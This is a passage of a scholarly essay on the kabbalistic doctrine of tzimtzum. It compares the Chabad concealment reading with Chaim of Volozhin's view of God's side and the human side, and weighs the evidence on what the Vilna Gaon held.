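Shneur Zalman thinks that if God's word is all that keeps a creature in existence, the creature is nothing compared with that word. He illustrates this with sunlight, in a passage translated with commentary in the Steinsaltz Center's *Shaar Hayichud Vehaemuna, Chapter 3*. On earth, a ray of sunlight is plainly something. The same light must also be present in the sun, since light that can travel so far can also shine at its source. But nobody could pick out a ray there, because in the sun there is only the sun, and so Shneur Zalman says that the ray there counts as "absolute nothingness".

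Creatures are like rays, and the divine speech that sustains them is like the sun. People think creatures exist independently only because their eyes cannot see that speech. If they could see it, he writes, they would no longer see the material object at all.

Shneur Zalman then points out where the comparison fails. A ray on earth looks like a separate thing because the sun is somewhere else. Creatures never leave their source, so they are like rays still inside the sun and ought to have disappeared into it. He therefore has to explain why there seems to be a world at all.

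This difficulty arises only on the concealment reading. For Ricchi, the sun really is elsewhere, so there is nothing odd about a visible ray.

### The screen

Shneur Zalman's answer, in the Steinsaltz Center's *Shaar Hayichud Vehaemuna, Chapter 4*, uses a verse from Psalm 84 that calls the Lord God "a sun and a shield". He connects the verse's four-letter divine name with the Hebrew for "being" and reads it as the sun, the power that brings everything into existence. The verse's other divine name, Elohim, is the shield. The Talmud says that the sun has a sheath, which lets creatures bear it, and Elohim likewise screens the life that comes from the four-letter name. Shneur Zalman calls this screening contraction. The life-force is present in the creature's body but hidden, so the body seems to exist on its own.

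He regards God's power to hide as equal to his power to create. Creatures cannot make something out of nothing, and they cannot understand how God does it or how God hides the life-force from the thing it keeps alive.

Shneur Zalman says that the screen hiding God is also God, since there is nothing besides him. He borrows a rabbinic image of a snail, whose garment is part of its body. He also compares the screen to speech. The throat, palate, tongue, teeth and lips divide a formless breath into the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, and without those limits there would be no words.

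Shneur Zalman gives a reason for the hiding in the Steinsaltz Center's *Shaar Hayichud Vehaemuna, Chapter 7*. God created the world to reveal his kingship, and there is no king without a people. Shneur Zalman connects the Hebrew word for "people", *am*, with a word for dimness, as in coals whose fire no longer shows. Having many children, or even many ministers, does not make a man a king. A king needs subjects who are distant from him and feel separate. Shneur Zalman's king is among his subjects and needs them not to notice him, unlike Ricchi's king, who keeps away from his subjects' filth to protect his honour.

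Shneur Zalman says that the screen makes creatures seem separate and also that it keeps them from dissolving into God. If the screen changed only how things seem, someone would already have to exist to perceive them that way. The Steinsaltz Center's commentary combines the two descriptions in the claim that a creature exists as long as it is conscious of not being divine. This is more plausible for people than for stones, which Shneur Zalman's argument is also meant to cover.

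Scholars disagree over whether this leaves a real world. Rivka Schatz-Uffenheimer and, more forcefully, Rachel Elior took Chabad to teach acosmism. Eli Rubin argues against them in his 2025 book *Kabbalah and the Rupture of Modernity*, which follows the idea of contraction through all seven Chabad rebbes. According to Reiser's (2026) review, *Eli Rubin, Kabbalah and the Rupture of Modernity*, Rubin concludes that Shneur Zalman "believed the world to be real". On this reading, the world is like nothing because it depends wholly on God, but it is not literally nothing. Yoram Jacobson had already argued much of this in Hebrew.

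The sun comparison supports Rubin, because Shneur Zalman insists that the ray is present in the sun, so "nothing" there seems to mean having no standing of its own. Yet he also writes that we call creatures things only because we see with eyes of flesh, and Elior's is a natural reading of that sentence. Rubin's reading fits the Gate better overall, since a king needs a people that exists.

### The argument from God's knowledge

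Shneur Zalman turns on the literalists in chapter 7, in a passage that the first printed editions left out. He repeats Ergas's objection that only bodies contract and then adds his own argument from God's knowledge. The literalists agreed that God knows and governs everything in this world, and he tries to show that they cannot consistently hold this while also holding that God has left it. His argument can be set out in six steps:

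1. God knows every creature in this world and watches over it.
2. This knowledge adds nothing to God. He did not become more complex, or learn something new, when creatures came into existence.
3. God therefore does not find out about creatures by looking at them from outside, as people do. He knows them by knowing himself.
4. In God, as Maimonides taught, the knower, the known and the knowledge are one. God's knowledge is therefore the same as his essence.
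5. God's knowledge surrounds each creature in actual fact, because this knowledge is what gives the creature life and brings it out of nothing.
6. God's essence is therefore present wherever there is a creature, and he cannot have withdrawn it from the world.

Shneur Zalman states the fifth step only a little later in the chapter, where he explains the Zohar's phrase that God "encompasses all worlds". The argument needs this step because without it God could know the world perfectly by knowing himself and still be absent from it. When a person thinks about an object, he writes, the mind surrounds only a picture of the object, whereas God's thought surrounds the object itself. Thinking about a neighbour does not keep him alive, but the Steinsaltz Center compares God's thought to that of a novelist, whose characters live only in the thoughts that invent them.

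Ricchi could not deny that God knows the world, because he held that providence reaches every part of the vacated space.

Ricchi could deny that God's knowledge is his essence. Judah Loew of Prague, the sixteenth-century rabbi known as the Maharal, did so. According to an Israel National News lesson on the *Tanya*, he held that God himself is beyond all description and that God created his knowledge, just as he created his speech and actions. This would let Ricchi say that God's knowledge is in the world but his essence is not. But the providence in the world would then also be something God created. When Ricchi says that no place is empty of providence, he would mean only that something God made, not God himself, watches over every place.

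Shneur Zalman also qualifies Maimonides' formula. The Steinsaltz Center notes that in the first part of the *Tanya* he limits it to the world of emanation, the highest of the four worlds, where the infinite light is clothed in the sefirot. Above that level God is beyond anything that could be called knowledge. A literalist could therefore reply that the argument shows only that God's light, in the form it takes in emanation, is in the world, not that his essence is. This is a serious gap, since chapter 7 speaks of essence. Perhaps Shneur Zalman thought he needed only premises his opponents already accepted. In that case the argument works against literalists who follow Maimonides but not against those who follow the Maharal.

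Ricchi's best option was probably to deny that God's knowledge directly sustains each creature. In Maimonides' legal code, God knows all things by knowing himself because everything depends on him for its existence. That can be true whether the source is near or distant. Ricchi could then say that creatures are sustained by the residue in the space, which he thought had more creative power than people can imagine. He would have to explain how the residue, which is not God's essence, can keep things from returning to nothingness at every moment, since Shneur Zalman holds that only God can do this. That is a real difficulty, but a smaller one than giving up providence or making it a creature.

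Shneur Zalman admits that no one can understand how God is one with his knowledge, yet he uses that unity to draw a conclusion about where God is. Ricchi might also have objected to this, but the objection is weaker than it looks, because people can reason from a statement without being able to picture what makes it true. Ricchi's opponents did this when they reasoned from the belief that God has no body.

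Shneur Zalman answers Ricchi's worry about God's honour more successfully. He concedes that God fills the world somewhat as a soul fills a body, but notes that a soul is caught in its body and suffers when the body is struck, chilled or burned. God fills the worlds without being caught in them, so nothing that happens there affects him, and dirt cannot degrade him.

### What God hid, and what cannot be hidden

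Shneur Zalman used the familiar distinction between God's essence and his light to limit what the contraction could have hidden. In an oral discourse that his grandson later published, he said that contraction and concealment apply only to the light, not to its source, the "luminary". Menachem Mendel Schneerson (1902–1994), the seventh and last Chabad rebbe, treated this as the defining feature of his school's position. In a letter that Abraham reads out in his lecture, Schneerson places Chabad with those who hold that God hid his light without removing it, and did not hide his essence at all.

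Kabbalists use "light" to mean God showing himself. They chose this image partly because light depends on its source, as sunlight disappears at once when a barrier blocks it. Light also shows something of what its source is like, so people can tell sunlight from firelight. Chabad teachers distinguish the light before the contraction from the ray that entered the space afterwards. They compare the ray to ordinary sunlight, which reaches places that would otherwise be dark. Before the contraction there was nowhere for light to go, so they compare the earlier light to the sun's ability to shine. The contraction hid this earlier light, which showed God as infinite and left no room for anything else.

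Other things make their existence known, a table by taking up space and an idea by having a definite content. On this view, God's existence does not depend on making itself known, so he is no less present when he does not show himself. Hiding something means preventing it from showing, and since God's essence is not a form of showing, there is nothing in it to hide.

Shneur Zalman went further and said that the luminary is revealed. Chabad writers explain this revelation as a plain awareness that God exists, which needs no learning and does not give anyone something to understand. According to the essay *Absent Presence*, children have this awareness, although they do not understand how God shows himself or what he is.

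Chabad's claims about the revealed essence are hard to pin down. If nothing could count as the essence being hidden, it is unclear what calling it revealed adds. Many adults also lack the awareness that the essay finds in children. In *The Holy One, Blessed be He, and the World*, part of a 2025 exchange, Abraham dismissed the distinction between light and luminary as empty words. That is too harsh, because there is an obvious difference between existing and showing oneself, and Chabad needs little more than that to explain what the contraction did.

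### The teacher who sets his knowledge aside

Chabad teachers often explain contraction with the example of a teacher and a young pupil. Suppose a physicist wants to explain to a six-year-old why the moon does not fall down. If she starts with the equations, the child will learn nothing. So she puts aside her usual way of thinking about orbits and looks for the one point the explanation depends on, that the moon is always falling and always missing the earth. Then she tries to think of it as the child would, and perhaps ends up with a story about a ball. Someone throws the ball and it lands nearby. He throws it harder and it lands farther away. Finally, he throws it so hard that the ground curves away as fast as the ball drops, and it never lands.

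The physicist still knows all her physics. She can see the whole theory in the story she tells, but the child sees only a ball. Years later, the child may study mechanics and find that the theory was in the story. The physicist's full understanding corresponds to the infinite light, her putting it aside to the contraction, and her thread of explanation to the ray. The story corresponds to the world, where God is present in every detail even though the creatures see only the details.

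The example shows how someone can hold back a great deal without losing any of it, and how what is held back can be present, unrecognised, in what the other person receives. It also makes sense of Vital's insistence that all the light had to leave before the ray came in. A teacher who only cuts her lecture down to a tenth will probably still baffle the child, so she has to drop her own way of putting things and start again from the child's.

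But a literalist could use the same example. While the physicist tells the story, she stops thinking in equations, and her full understanding is absent from the conversation. Chabad teachers have to add that God, unlike a human teacher, can set his light aside for the pupil while it still shines as before for himself. The physicist also finds a child already sitting in front of her, whereas God has to create the pupil by the same act that hides the lesson.

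### How later rebbes used the contraction

In the Gate, God's hiding is mostly something that must be accepted for a world to exist, and a wise person tries to see past it. In Rubin's account, later rebbes increasingly found something in the hiding that the original light could not provide.

*Divinity and History in the World of Chabad*, Kopel's review of Rubin's book, gives examples. The third rebbe, also named Menachem Mendel Schneerson, taught that the infinite light drowns out God's "essential language", so God has to hide the light before he can express himself in finite words. For the fifth rebbe, Shalom DovBer Schneersohn, the contraction makes possible a light from God's essence that had never shone before. Human beings draw this light down through their actions, and so do more than recover what the contraction hid.

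Shmuel Schneersohn, the fourth rebbe, came between them and emphasized the residue most. *Covert Luminosity* credits Moses Zacuto, a seventeenth-century kabbalist, with introducing the residue into the story of the contraction, although ibn Tabul's account already had one. Shneur Zalman took it to mean that even the withdrawal left behind something of God's self-revelation. According to Reiser's summary of Rubin, Shmuel later treated finite matter itself as a facet of God's infinite being that carries such a trace. Rubin links this teaching to the split of 1866, when some of the Hasidim followed Shmuel's elder brother to a rival court. Kopel finds the link plausible but thinks Rubin asserts it more confidently than the evidence allows.

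The seventh rebbe made the boldest change. He taught that the contraction goes against God's original will for the light to shine, and so opens the possibility of sin. Human beings can transform it through their work, and in that sense they rescue God. Reiser also reports that the rebbe drew on quantum physics to partly rehabilitate the literal reading as a truth that belongs to a "lower world", although his school had begun by calling that reading an error. He was still not a literalist, because he held that the higher truth is that God never left. But his concession suggests that "God is only hidden" had come to seem too weak a description of what creatures experience.

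This sequence may be too neat. Tworek points out that the rebbes taught mostly in sermons on the weekly Torah reading and in letters about particular occasions, and were not always consistent. He thinks Rubin, who is a Lubavitch Hasid as well as a scholar, makes them sound too much like systematic philosophers. The objection is weaker for the Gate of Unity and Faith, where Shneur Zalman builds an argument from one chapter to the next.

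### Abraham's objection

Abraham, an Israeli rabbi, thinks the concealment reading is too incoherent to count as a position. He first argues that people must exist, because even if they were wrong about everything they saw, someone would have to be there to be wrong. A theory on which there is nothing but God therefore denies what everyone knows most directly. He then asks whom God is hiding from, since if no one else exists, God must be telling parables to himself. Finally, he objects that the metaphor stands for nothing, since the infinite light fills everything just as it did before tzimtzum.

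The acosmism that Elior finds in Chabad seems to face a decisive objection. If creatures are an illusion, someone must be having that illusion, and the only candidate left is God, who is supposed to have no illusions.

The best reply is to give up acosmism and hold, with Rubin, that creatures are real but wholly dependent on God. Then God has someone to hide from, and the contraction stands for something definite, the limit on knowledge that Drob describes. Drob writes that God is incompletely known in a certain region of being, which becomes our world. The metaphor would mean that God keeps creatures in existence without their being able to perceive him doing it. That is a fact about the world, and without it things would be very different, because on Shneur Zalman's account creatures who fully perceived their source would dissolve into it.

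A version of the difficulty remains, since God cannot hide from creatures who do not exist until he hides. The defender can answer that creating and hiding are one act. When a novelist writes about a woman who has never heard of him, he makes her ignorant of him in the act of creating her. But the woman in the novel has no mind, so she is not ignorant of anything. The reply works only if creatures, unlike her, have a point of view of their own. "There is nothing besides God" must then mean that nothing exists independently of God, which is a weaker claim than much of Shneur Zalman's language suggests.

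Abraham could still object that if creatures really do have views of their own, then something in the world is not God, and God has made room for it, which sounds rather like a literal contraction. A defender of Chabad can reply that God may make room for a creature's limited view without leaving the place where the creature stands.

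## Chaim of Volozhin: one world seen from two sides

Chaim of Volozhin (1749–1821) was not a Hasid, but he based his account of the contraction on the difference between how God sees the world and how creatures see it. He was the leading pupil of Elijah of Vilna, the Vilna Gaon, and founded a famous Talmudic academy at Volozhin. In the third part, or "gate", of *Nefesh HaChaim* ("The Soul of Life"), published posthumously in 1824, Chaim teaches that God hid but did not leave. Nothing has changed from God's side (*mitzido*) since before creation, but from our side (*mitzideinu*) there is a world with different places and things, and with duties for the people who live there.

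### The place of the world

Chaim starts from the rabbinic saying that God is the place of the world, which Ergas had also used. In the English text of Seforim Library's *Nefesh HaChaim*, he first gives its plain sense, that God holds up the worlds as a place holds up whatever stands on it. But a jug on a shelf exists in its own right, and the shelf only keeps it from falling. The worlds have no existence of their own, so they would cease to exist if God stopped willing them for a moment. Chaim thinks the usual comparison with soul and body fails for the same reason, since a body still exists after the soul leaves it.

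Another reason he keeps the word "place" is that God sustains pure and impure things without changing, just as a shelf can hold very different vessels and stay the same.

Chaim's conclusion is as extreme as anything in the *Tanya*. He takes the verse "there is none besides him" literally, and writes that one could say there is no creature or world at all, only God's essence. Sefaria's *Nefesh HaChayim, Gate III.4* translates him as saying that God is "still now just as He was before the creation", even in the space where the worlds stand. A Chabad periodical quoted this passage to show that Chaim had come to agree with Shneur Zalman. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Theological Dispute with Practical Implications* points out that the quotation omitted the start of the sentence, where Chaim says that all this is true from God's perspective.

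Chaim needs that qualification to make sense of his own sources. If God fills every world equally, Chaim has to explain why Vital's *Etz Chaim* has Ein Sof touching only the world of emanation and not the three worlds below it, and why the rabbis counted ten grades of holiness among places in the land of Israel. He adds that Luria distinguished between the worlds even in God's foreknowledge of what people will do. He answers that God is equally present everywhere from God's own side, and that all the differences belong to ours.

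He finds the two sides even in the ordinary Hebrew title "the Holy One, blessed be He". "Holy" means set apart, and describes God from his own side, where no one can add anything to him. "Blessed" describes God in his connection with the worlds, which need blessing and receive more of it when people act well.

### What the circle and the line stand for

In chapter 7, Chaim applies this to Luria. He argues that the verb behind "tzimtzum" can mean covering, and cites a rabbinic legend in which a woman covers her face and so does not see the king. The example fits his reading because the king has not moved, though it is weaker evidence of what Luria meant. It shows that the word could mean covering, but Vital wrote that the light withdrew from a point in every direction, which does not fit covering well.

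Chaim explains the rest of Vital's story more successfully. He reasons that God could have hidden himself equally everywhere, in which case creatures would have met the same concealment in every direction, as inside a circle, with no above or below. God chose instead to let his light show in degrees, more in the higher worlds and less in the lower, and Chaim identifies this graded light with the ray. When Vital writes that the ray spreads slowly, Chaim takes him to mean that the light shows through a great many degrees. He takes the ray's stopping short of the far side to mean that creatures can make out no divine light at all in the lowest places, where the forces of evil are. For Chaim, the vacated space is the world as it looks to creatures who cannot see that God fills it.

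Chaim explains what the metaphor stands for, which Ergas never quite did. He takes the contraction and the ray to describe what creatures can and cannot perceive of a God who is wholly present.

### "Filling" and "surrounding"

The Zohar describes God as both "filling all worlds" and "surrounding all worlds". Shneur Zalman had already given these phrases fixed meanings, and Chaim reversed them.

In the *Tanya*, Shneur Zalman says that God's infinite light "surrounds" the world, even though the light is inside it. According to the Israel National News lesson, very little life shows in this physical world, no more than in stones and plants. The rest of the light is there too, but he calls it "surrounding" because it does not show. He uses "filling" for the small, measured life-force inside each creature, according to the commentary from Chabad of Rochester.

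Chaim uses "filling" for God's full and equal presence, which creatures cannot perceive, and "surrounding" for how God appears from our side. LPI Torah's *The Dual Perspective of Reality* explains that he chose the word "surrounding" because God seems to us to stand around his creation and give it space to exist independently.

| What the phrase describes | Shneur Zalman | Chaim of Volozhin |
|---|---|---|
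| God's full presence in the world, hidden from creatures | "surrounding" | "filling" |
| What reaches creatures, in limited measure | "filling" | "surrounding" |

Naor reports that Shlomo Fisher, a Jerusalem rabbi, considered the reversal a matter of semantics, while others have taken it for a real dispute about how to see the world. Fisher has a good case as far as the two phrases go, since swapping them throughout *Nefesh HaChaim* would produce a text that a Chabad reader would mostly recognise. Shneur Zalman also had the idea of two perspectives, though without Chaim's names for them. Fraenkel, who believes that all parties really agreed, quotes a passage from the fourth part of the *Tanya*. There, a creature is like a ray inside the sun in God's awareness, which runs from above to below, but entirely separate in its own awareness, which runs from below to above.

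But some differences remain after the words are swapped. Chabad teachers held that God's essence was never hidden and that even children have a plain awareness of it. Chaim writes that God's essence, as it fills all worlds, is hidden from our understanding. In the letter that Abraham reads out, Schneerson therefore treats *Nefesh HaChaim* as a separate position, in which the concealment applies to the luminary as well as the light.

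Eizik of Homel, a major disciple of Shneur Zalman, described the practical result from the Hasidic side. He wrote that all Hasidim have the faith that "Altz iz Gott" (Yiddish for "All is God"), while the Mitnagdim have it only in a very concealed way. He meant this as a criticism, but Chaim might have accepted it as a fair description, because he thought most people should keep this belief at a distance.

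### Holy thoughts in filthy alleys

Chaim writes that he would have preferred to say nothing about God's side. The early rabbis had only hinted at it, and he compares it to embers, which warm a person who stands back and burn one who comes too close. But he complains that in his own day even fools were repeating that everything everywhere is complete divinity, and that very young men were trying to live by the idea. He wrote to warn them, using a law about thinking as his example.

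Rabbi Yochanan rules in the Talmud that a person may think about Torah anywhere except in a bathhouse or a latrine, and the same restriction covers filthy alleys. Suppose a student walking home through an alley with sewage in it reviews the passage he learned that morning. He reasons that this must be allowed because God fills the alley as much as the study hall. According to Chaim, he has let the evil inclination talk him into an offence for which the rabbis said a person loses his share in the world to come.

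Chaim agrees with what the student believes about God. The student's mistake is to turn a fact about God's side into a rule for the human side. Chaim also doesn't think the student has exposed God to dirt. He says God stays pure in every place he fills, just as a soul stays pure in a body whose organs are full of filth. So the ban applies because an alley and a study hall are different places for people, not because God needs to be kept clean.

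The legal discussion of the ban supports the same reading. Sefaria's *Drisha, Orach Chayim 85.1*, from Joshua Falk's commentary on a medieval law code, tries to reconcile the Jerusalem Talmud, which allows a person to think about Torah in a latrine, with the Babylonian Talmud, which forbids it. Falk cites an earlier authority, Rabbi Manoach, who answers that the ban applies to deliberately turning one's mind to Torah there, but not to a scholar who knows his learning so well that it comes to him against his will. The Babylonian Talmud has such a case. Rava passed on a ruling that Elazar son of Simeon had stated in a latrine, and the Talmud explains that Elazar could not help it. If the harm lay in bringing holy words and filth together, intention should matter less. The exception makes more sense if the law is about the respect a person shows.

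This also shows a gap in the student's reasoning. God's equal presence would erase the distinction between alley and study hall only if that distinction marked a difference in God's presence, and Chaim denies that it does. He holds that a place's grade of holiness depends on how much of God's light shows there, and that God's commands determine what people must do about these grades. He feared that people would draw the student's conclusion anyway, because it is easy to draw and often convenient.

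That fear had some basis. Yeshivat Har Etzion quotes Jacob Joseph of Polnoye, a close student of the Baal Shem Tov, as teaching that a perfect man can serve God through eating, drinking, sex and business, since nothing is separate from God. Jacob Joseph also passed on a teaching that such acts, done with pure intentions, may be worth more than a commandment performed without closeness to God. He was not permitting anything forbidden, but someone who believes that a meal can be as good as a prayer has less reason to pray on time, and late prayer was one of the Mitnagdim's complaints.

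But Yeshivat Har Etzion goes too far in attributing to Chaim the view that Hasidic contemplation contradicts a life of commandments. Shneur Zalman himself wrote a widely respected code of Jewish law, as Fraenkel notes, and would hardly have approved of breaking it.

### When God's side may be thought about

Chaim forbids any inquiry into how God can fill everything while a world exists, and says no one could succeed at it. He thinks Moses was asking to understand exactly this when he asked to see God's glory, and God refused. But Chaim wants learned and observant people to know in general terms that God fills everything even though a world exists, because the knowledge gives warmth to their prayers.

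For Chaim, the Shema, the declaration of God's unity that Jews recite morning and evening, shows how much a worshipper should contemplate the world from God's side. At the word "one", and only for that word, the worshipper should have in mind that there is nothing besides God. The next line blesses the name of God's glorious kingdom for ever. A kingdom has subjects, so this line returns the worshipper to the human view of a world that God rules and that needs his blessing.

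Knowledge of God's side can even support the law. Chaim connects the Hebrew term for desecrating God's name with the word for an empty space, which Luria's pupils used for the vacated space. He says that a person who sins in secret behaves as if the place where he stands were empty of God. Ricchi believed in the empty space out of concern for God's honour, whereas Chaim holds that acting as though it were real dishonours God.

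### How two schools kept the law

Ross (2014), in *The Doctrine of "Tzimtzum Shelo Kepshuto" and Its Power*, compares how Chabad and Volozhin dealt with the threat that figurative tzimtzum poses to religious law. If only an illusion of selfhood separates people from God, they need only a change of consciousness to be united with him. But a life of law depends on a world of distinct things, some holy and some not. Ross argues that both schools accepted the figurative reading and then looked for a way to keep it from undermining the law.

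Ross describes three levels. The first is everything that exists, which no one can describe, even by calling it God. The second is how creatures imagine God's relation to the world from his own point of view, and here both schools say that nothing exists except God. The third is how that relation looks from the creatures' point of view, and Ross places the disagreement almost entirely on this level.

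For Shneur Zalman, on her account, the light that sustains this world differs in kind from the infinite light it comes from. None of God's unity reaches the world by itself, so people have to break through their sense of being separate and draw that unity down, with Torah study and the commandments as important tools. For Chaim, the light stays the same in kind as it descends and only looks divided into grades because of how creatures perceive it. The world is therefore still connected to its source, and people strengthen that connection by studying and keeping the law in the world as they find it, without trying to change their consciousness.

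Each solution has a weakness. If the commandments are tools for overcoming separateness, someone may claim to have found a better tool, or to have already overcome it. Chaim avoids this problem because he holds that people never stop living on our side. But he protects the law partly by telling people not to think about something he also tells them is true. Abraham asks why, if it is true, people shouldn't live by it.

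### Two truths, or one truth and an appearance?

The best answer to Abraham would be that the view from our side is also true. Yeshivat Har Etzion reads Chaim this way and says of the world as people know it, "This reality is real and not illusory."

Chaim bases the view from our side on what the senses perceive and what God has commanded. The senses might be mistaken, but God gave the commandments and presumably knows whether anyone exists to receive them. Chaim also writes that God contracted his glory so that worlds and creatures could exist, and he calls the differences between places a foundation of the faith.

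Other passages better fit the view that the contraction is only an appearance. Chaim writes that from God's side the worlds count as if they did not exist, and that the space only seems to be empty of God. LPI Torah therefore calls the contraction an illusion. Ross quotes Eliyahu Dessler, a twentieth-century teacher of Jewish ethics, who held that creation is real "only in and of itself, relative to itself".

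Which reading is right may not matter for most of the law. In physics there are wavelengths of light but no red, yet a driver who runs a red light is still guilty, because traffic law deals with what drivers can see. In the same way, God could bind people to distinctions that exist only in their perception, so the student in the alley has no excuse on either reading.

The rule works even if the light only looks red, but a choice that only looks free is not free. If our side is just a useful appearance, then so are the student and his decision to think about Torah in the alley. Some Hasidim did conclude that free choice is an illusion, but Chaim gives it a very large role, which would be strange if people only seemed to exist. According to Sefaria's *Nefesh Ha-Chayim Gate 1, Chapter 7*, man contains something of all the higher and lower powers, so God has given him the choice "to direct himself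 and the worlds in whichever way he desires".

The pure appearance reading also faces Abraham's question about whom God is hiding from. If he is hiding from creatures, then they at least are real, even if the differences between places are not, and so someone exists who can choose.

Ross compares the two sides with Immanuel Kant's distinction between things in themselves and things as they appear, a likeness that Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazic chief rabbi of Palestine, had already noticed. She adds that Kant was unsure what things in themselves are like, whereas the kabbalists were certain of God's unity and doubted the world. Kant could therefore grant that human actions look fully determined and still hope that people are free as they are in themselves. Chaim cannot put human freedom on the hidden side, because from that side there is only God, so freedom can exist only on our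 side.

Chaim's view works only if what is true from God's side is compatible with what is true from ours. "It is morning" can be true in Vilna and false in New York because the turning of the earth explains both. A similar account would have to explain how "there is nothing but God" and "this student chose" can both be true, but Chaim forbids people to look for one. He may fairly say that no human being could complete that inquiry, but then the reality of our side rests on God's having commanded people to act in it.

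*Nothing Else* (2019), by the philosopher Samuel Lebens, may offer a way to say more without prying into how God does it. Lebens argues that "there is nothing besides God" need not mean that the world is unreal or that God and the world are the same. He prefers "idealistic priority monism". Priority monism holds that one thing is basic and other things exist by depending on it, and the idealist version takes that dependence to be like the dependence of thoughts on a mind. This fits Chaim's opening argument well, since a jug that would vanish without its shelf is still a jug. It fits less well with his remark that one could say there is no world here at all, which would have to be an exaggeration.

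On this reading, the student exists and his choice can be his own, provided that someone who depends on God at every moment can still do otherwise. But he cannot make any difference to God. His choices can bring more or less blessing into the worlds, but Chaim says that from God's side there is nothing to add to, because everything is as it was before creation.

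## What the Vilna Gaon held, and whether the two camps disagreed

Elijah of Vilna (1720–1797), the Vilna Gaon, led the rabbis who opposed the Hasidim. Chabad writers and many historians say that he took the contraction literally. If he did, Chaim of Volozhin abandoned his teacher's view when he wrote that God had only hidden himself. Otherwise, the two camps may have fought for a generation without disagreeing about the doctrine that later writers put at the centre of their quarrel. No undisputed text by the Gaon settles the question, and the evidence consists of one angry letter, a few remarks in his commentaries, and reports by other people, most of whom had something to gain from the answer.

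### Bans, a burning and an offer

The conflict began over behaviour. In the spring of 1772 the leaders of the Vilna community, headed by their rabbi and the Gaon, issued a ban against the Hasidim. In the English version from the Jewish Theological Seminary (2022), they warn of a new group "not imagined by our ancestors" that forms its own associations in every city. According to the historian Emanuel Etkes, they forbade the Hasidim to hold their own prayer services, confiscated and burned Hasidic writings, arrested one leader and had another flogged. About a month later the community of Brody, in Galicia, joined in. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Chassidut*, Brody's leaders ordered people to strip in the middle of the street anyone who went about in white, as Hasidim did.

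Most of the charges concerned prayer and study. Elijah ben Solomon's *Epistle against the Hasidim*, a letter of the same year in the Gaon's name, complains that the Hasidim discourage Torah study, pray after the proper time, turn somersaults in front of the ark and make fun of scholars. It does not mention the contraction, and its most doctrinal complaint is that they avoid sadness, even over their own sins, because they think it cancels the unity of God.

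Beliefs may have played some part even then. The Gaon had refused to see Shneur Zalman and an older Hasidic leader, Menachem Mendel of Vitebsk, when they tried to visit him that winter. Shuchat (2018), in *Rabbi Hayyim of Volozhin's Polemic with Hassidism*, reports Etkes's explanation that the Gaon had heard of Hasidim belittling scholars and misreading passages of the Zohar, while claiming that their interpretation came from the prophet Elijah. Other historians have stressed power. Jacob Katz, for example, pointed out that the Hasidim were replacing rabbis with charismatic leaders. Shuchat thinks such accounts neglect the ideas, at least for the first generation. But he notes that many of the sources on the Gaon's attitude to Hasidism come through Chaim, which makes it hard to tell Chaim's views from those of his teacher.

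God's presence in the world became a prominent issue in the 1790s, after an unknown editor published *Tzavaat ha-Rivash* ("The Testament of the Baal Shem Tov"), a short collection of the Hasidic founder's teachings. It taught that everything contains holy sparks, even wood and stones. It also told readers that if a non-Jew started talking while they were praying, they should tell themselves that God's presence was in the man's mouth and that God had sent him to make them concentrate harder. Chassidisher Derher's *Reality* (2020), an article in a Chabad magazine, identifies this as the passage that led the Mitnagdim to burn the book.

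They burned it in Vilna on the eve of Passover, along with the leaven that Jews destroy on that day. The magazine gives the year as 1806, but that cannot be right, because it also reports that the Gaon wrote about the matter a year later, and he died in 1797. The Hebrew date probably has one wrong digit, which would put the burning in 1796.

The Gaon wrote his letter after rumours that he had softened. Jewish History Uncensored (2021), a podcast, dates it to 1796, while Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Kabbala, Sabbateanism and Chassidism* gives the Hebrew year 5557 and converts it to 1797. That Hebrew year began in October 1796, which may explain the discrepancy.

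In a 1797 letter that bears Shneur Zalman's name, the writer proposes to settle the dispute in writing. The Gaon would set out his objections in a signed letter, and Shneur Zalman would sign a reply. They would then publish the two letters together and send them to scholars near and far, who would decide by majority. The Gaon died soon afterwards, and the exchange never happened. If the offer was genuine, the exchange would have shown what the Gaon held and whether the two camps disagreed.

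### What the Gaon wrote

In his public letter the Gaon accuses the Hasidim of saying, "This is your God, Israel, in every tree and every stone." The words echo what the Israelites said about the golden calf, so he is charging them with idolatry. He adds that they pervert two verses, "Blessed be the glory of the Lord from His place" and "You give life to all of them." He also accuses their leaders of inventing a new teaching.

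Someone who held the concealment reading could have written part of this. Chaim complained about fools who kept repeating that everything is divinity, though he thought it true from God's side. But the Gaon calls the teaching an invention and says that the Hasidim have misread the Bible. People who think a belief is true but dangerous do not usually accuse others of making it up, so he seems to have rejected the doctrine itself, at least as he understood it, and not only its popularity.

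That does not make him a literalist about the contraction. A person can deny that God is in a stone without believing that God withdrew from it. A follower of Maimonides might say that a God without a body can neither be in a stone nor leave one. The Gaon also had a reason for alarm that had little to do with Luria's empty space. The followers of Sabbatai Zevi had introduced a new doctrine of how God relates to the world and had then broken the law. Yeshivat Har Etzion thinks he had this precedent in mind when he wrote the letter.

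The Vilna Gaon said little about the contraction itself, but in one remark he describes the ray as an extremely limited superintendence. Chabad writers emphasize this phrase because Ricchi thought that superintendence, or providence, was what reached the space after God's essence had left it. The phrase does resemble Ricchi's view, but these writers also grant that the Gaon did not think of the contraction as an event in time and space, and that he took it to be about how infinite and inconceivable God is. His phrase also describes only what enters the space. Chaim, for one, thought that the ray was limited but that God still filled the space.

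The most direct evidence on the other side is a set of notes that interpret the contraction figuratively, printed at the end of the Gaon's commentary on *Sifra di-Tzeniuta*, a short and obscure part of the Zohar. If the Gaon wrote them, they should outweigh everything else, since they address the point in dispute. Naor reports that Shlomo Elyashiv, the later literalist of the Gaon's school, cast doubt on them. His doubts deserve some respect because few people knew this literature better, but they were also convenient, since the notes contradicted his own position. Chaim wrote an introduction to the commentary, which ties the book to the Gaon's circle but does not prove that the Gaon wrote every note at the back.

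Fraenkel adds that the Gaon never used the expression "literal tzimtzum" in his writings. This is a weak argument because, as Fraenkel himself mentions, Shneur Zalman used it in only one passage of the *Tanya*, yet nobody doubts what Shneur Zalman thought about it. Still, since the Gaon never used the expression, anyone who calls him a literalist is drawing an inference.

Sedley, in *Differing Views on Tzimtzum*, says the Gaon held that God's essence literally withdrew while his will stayed in the world, so that people can still connect with him through it. On a rival account, the Gaon thought that only God's will contracted. Since readers can assign essence and will opposite roles, the texts are probably too thin to support either reading with much confidence.

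### Witnesses who never met him

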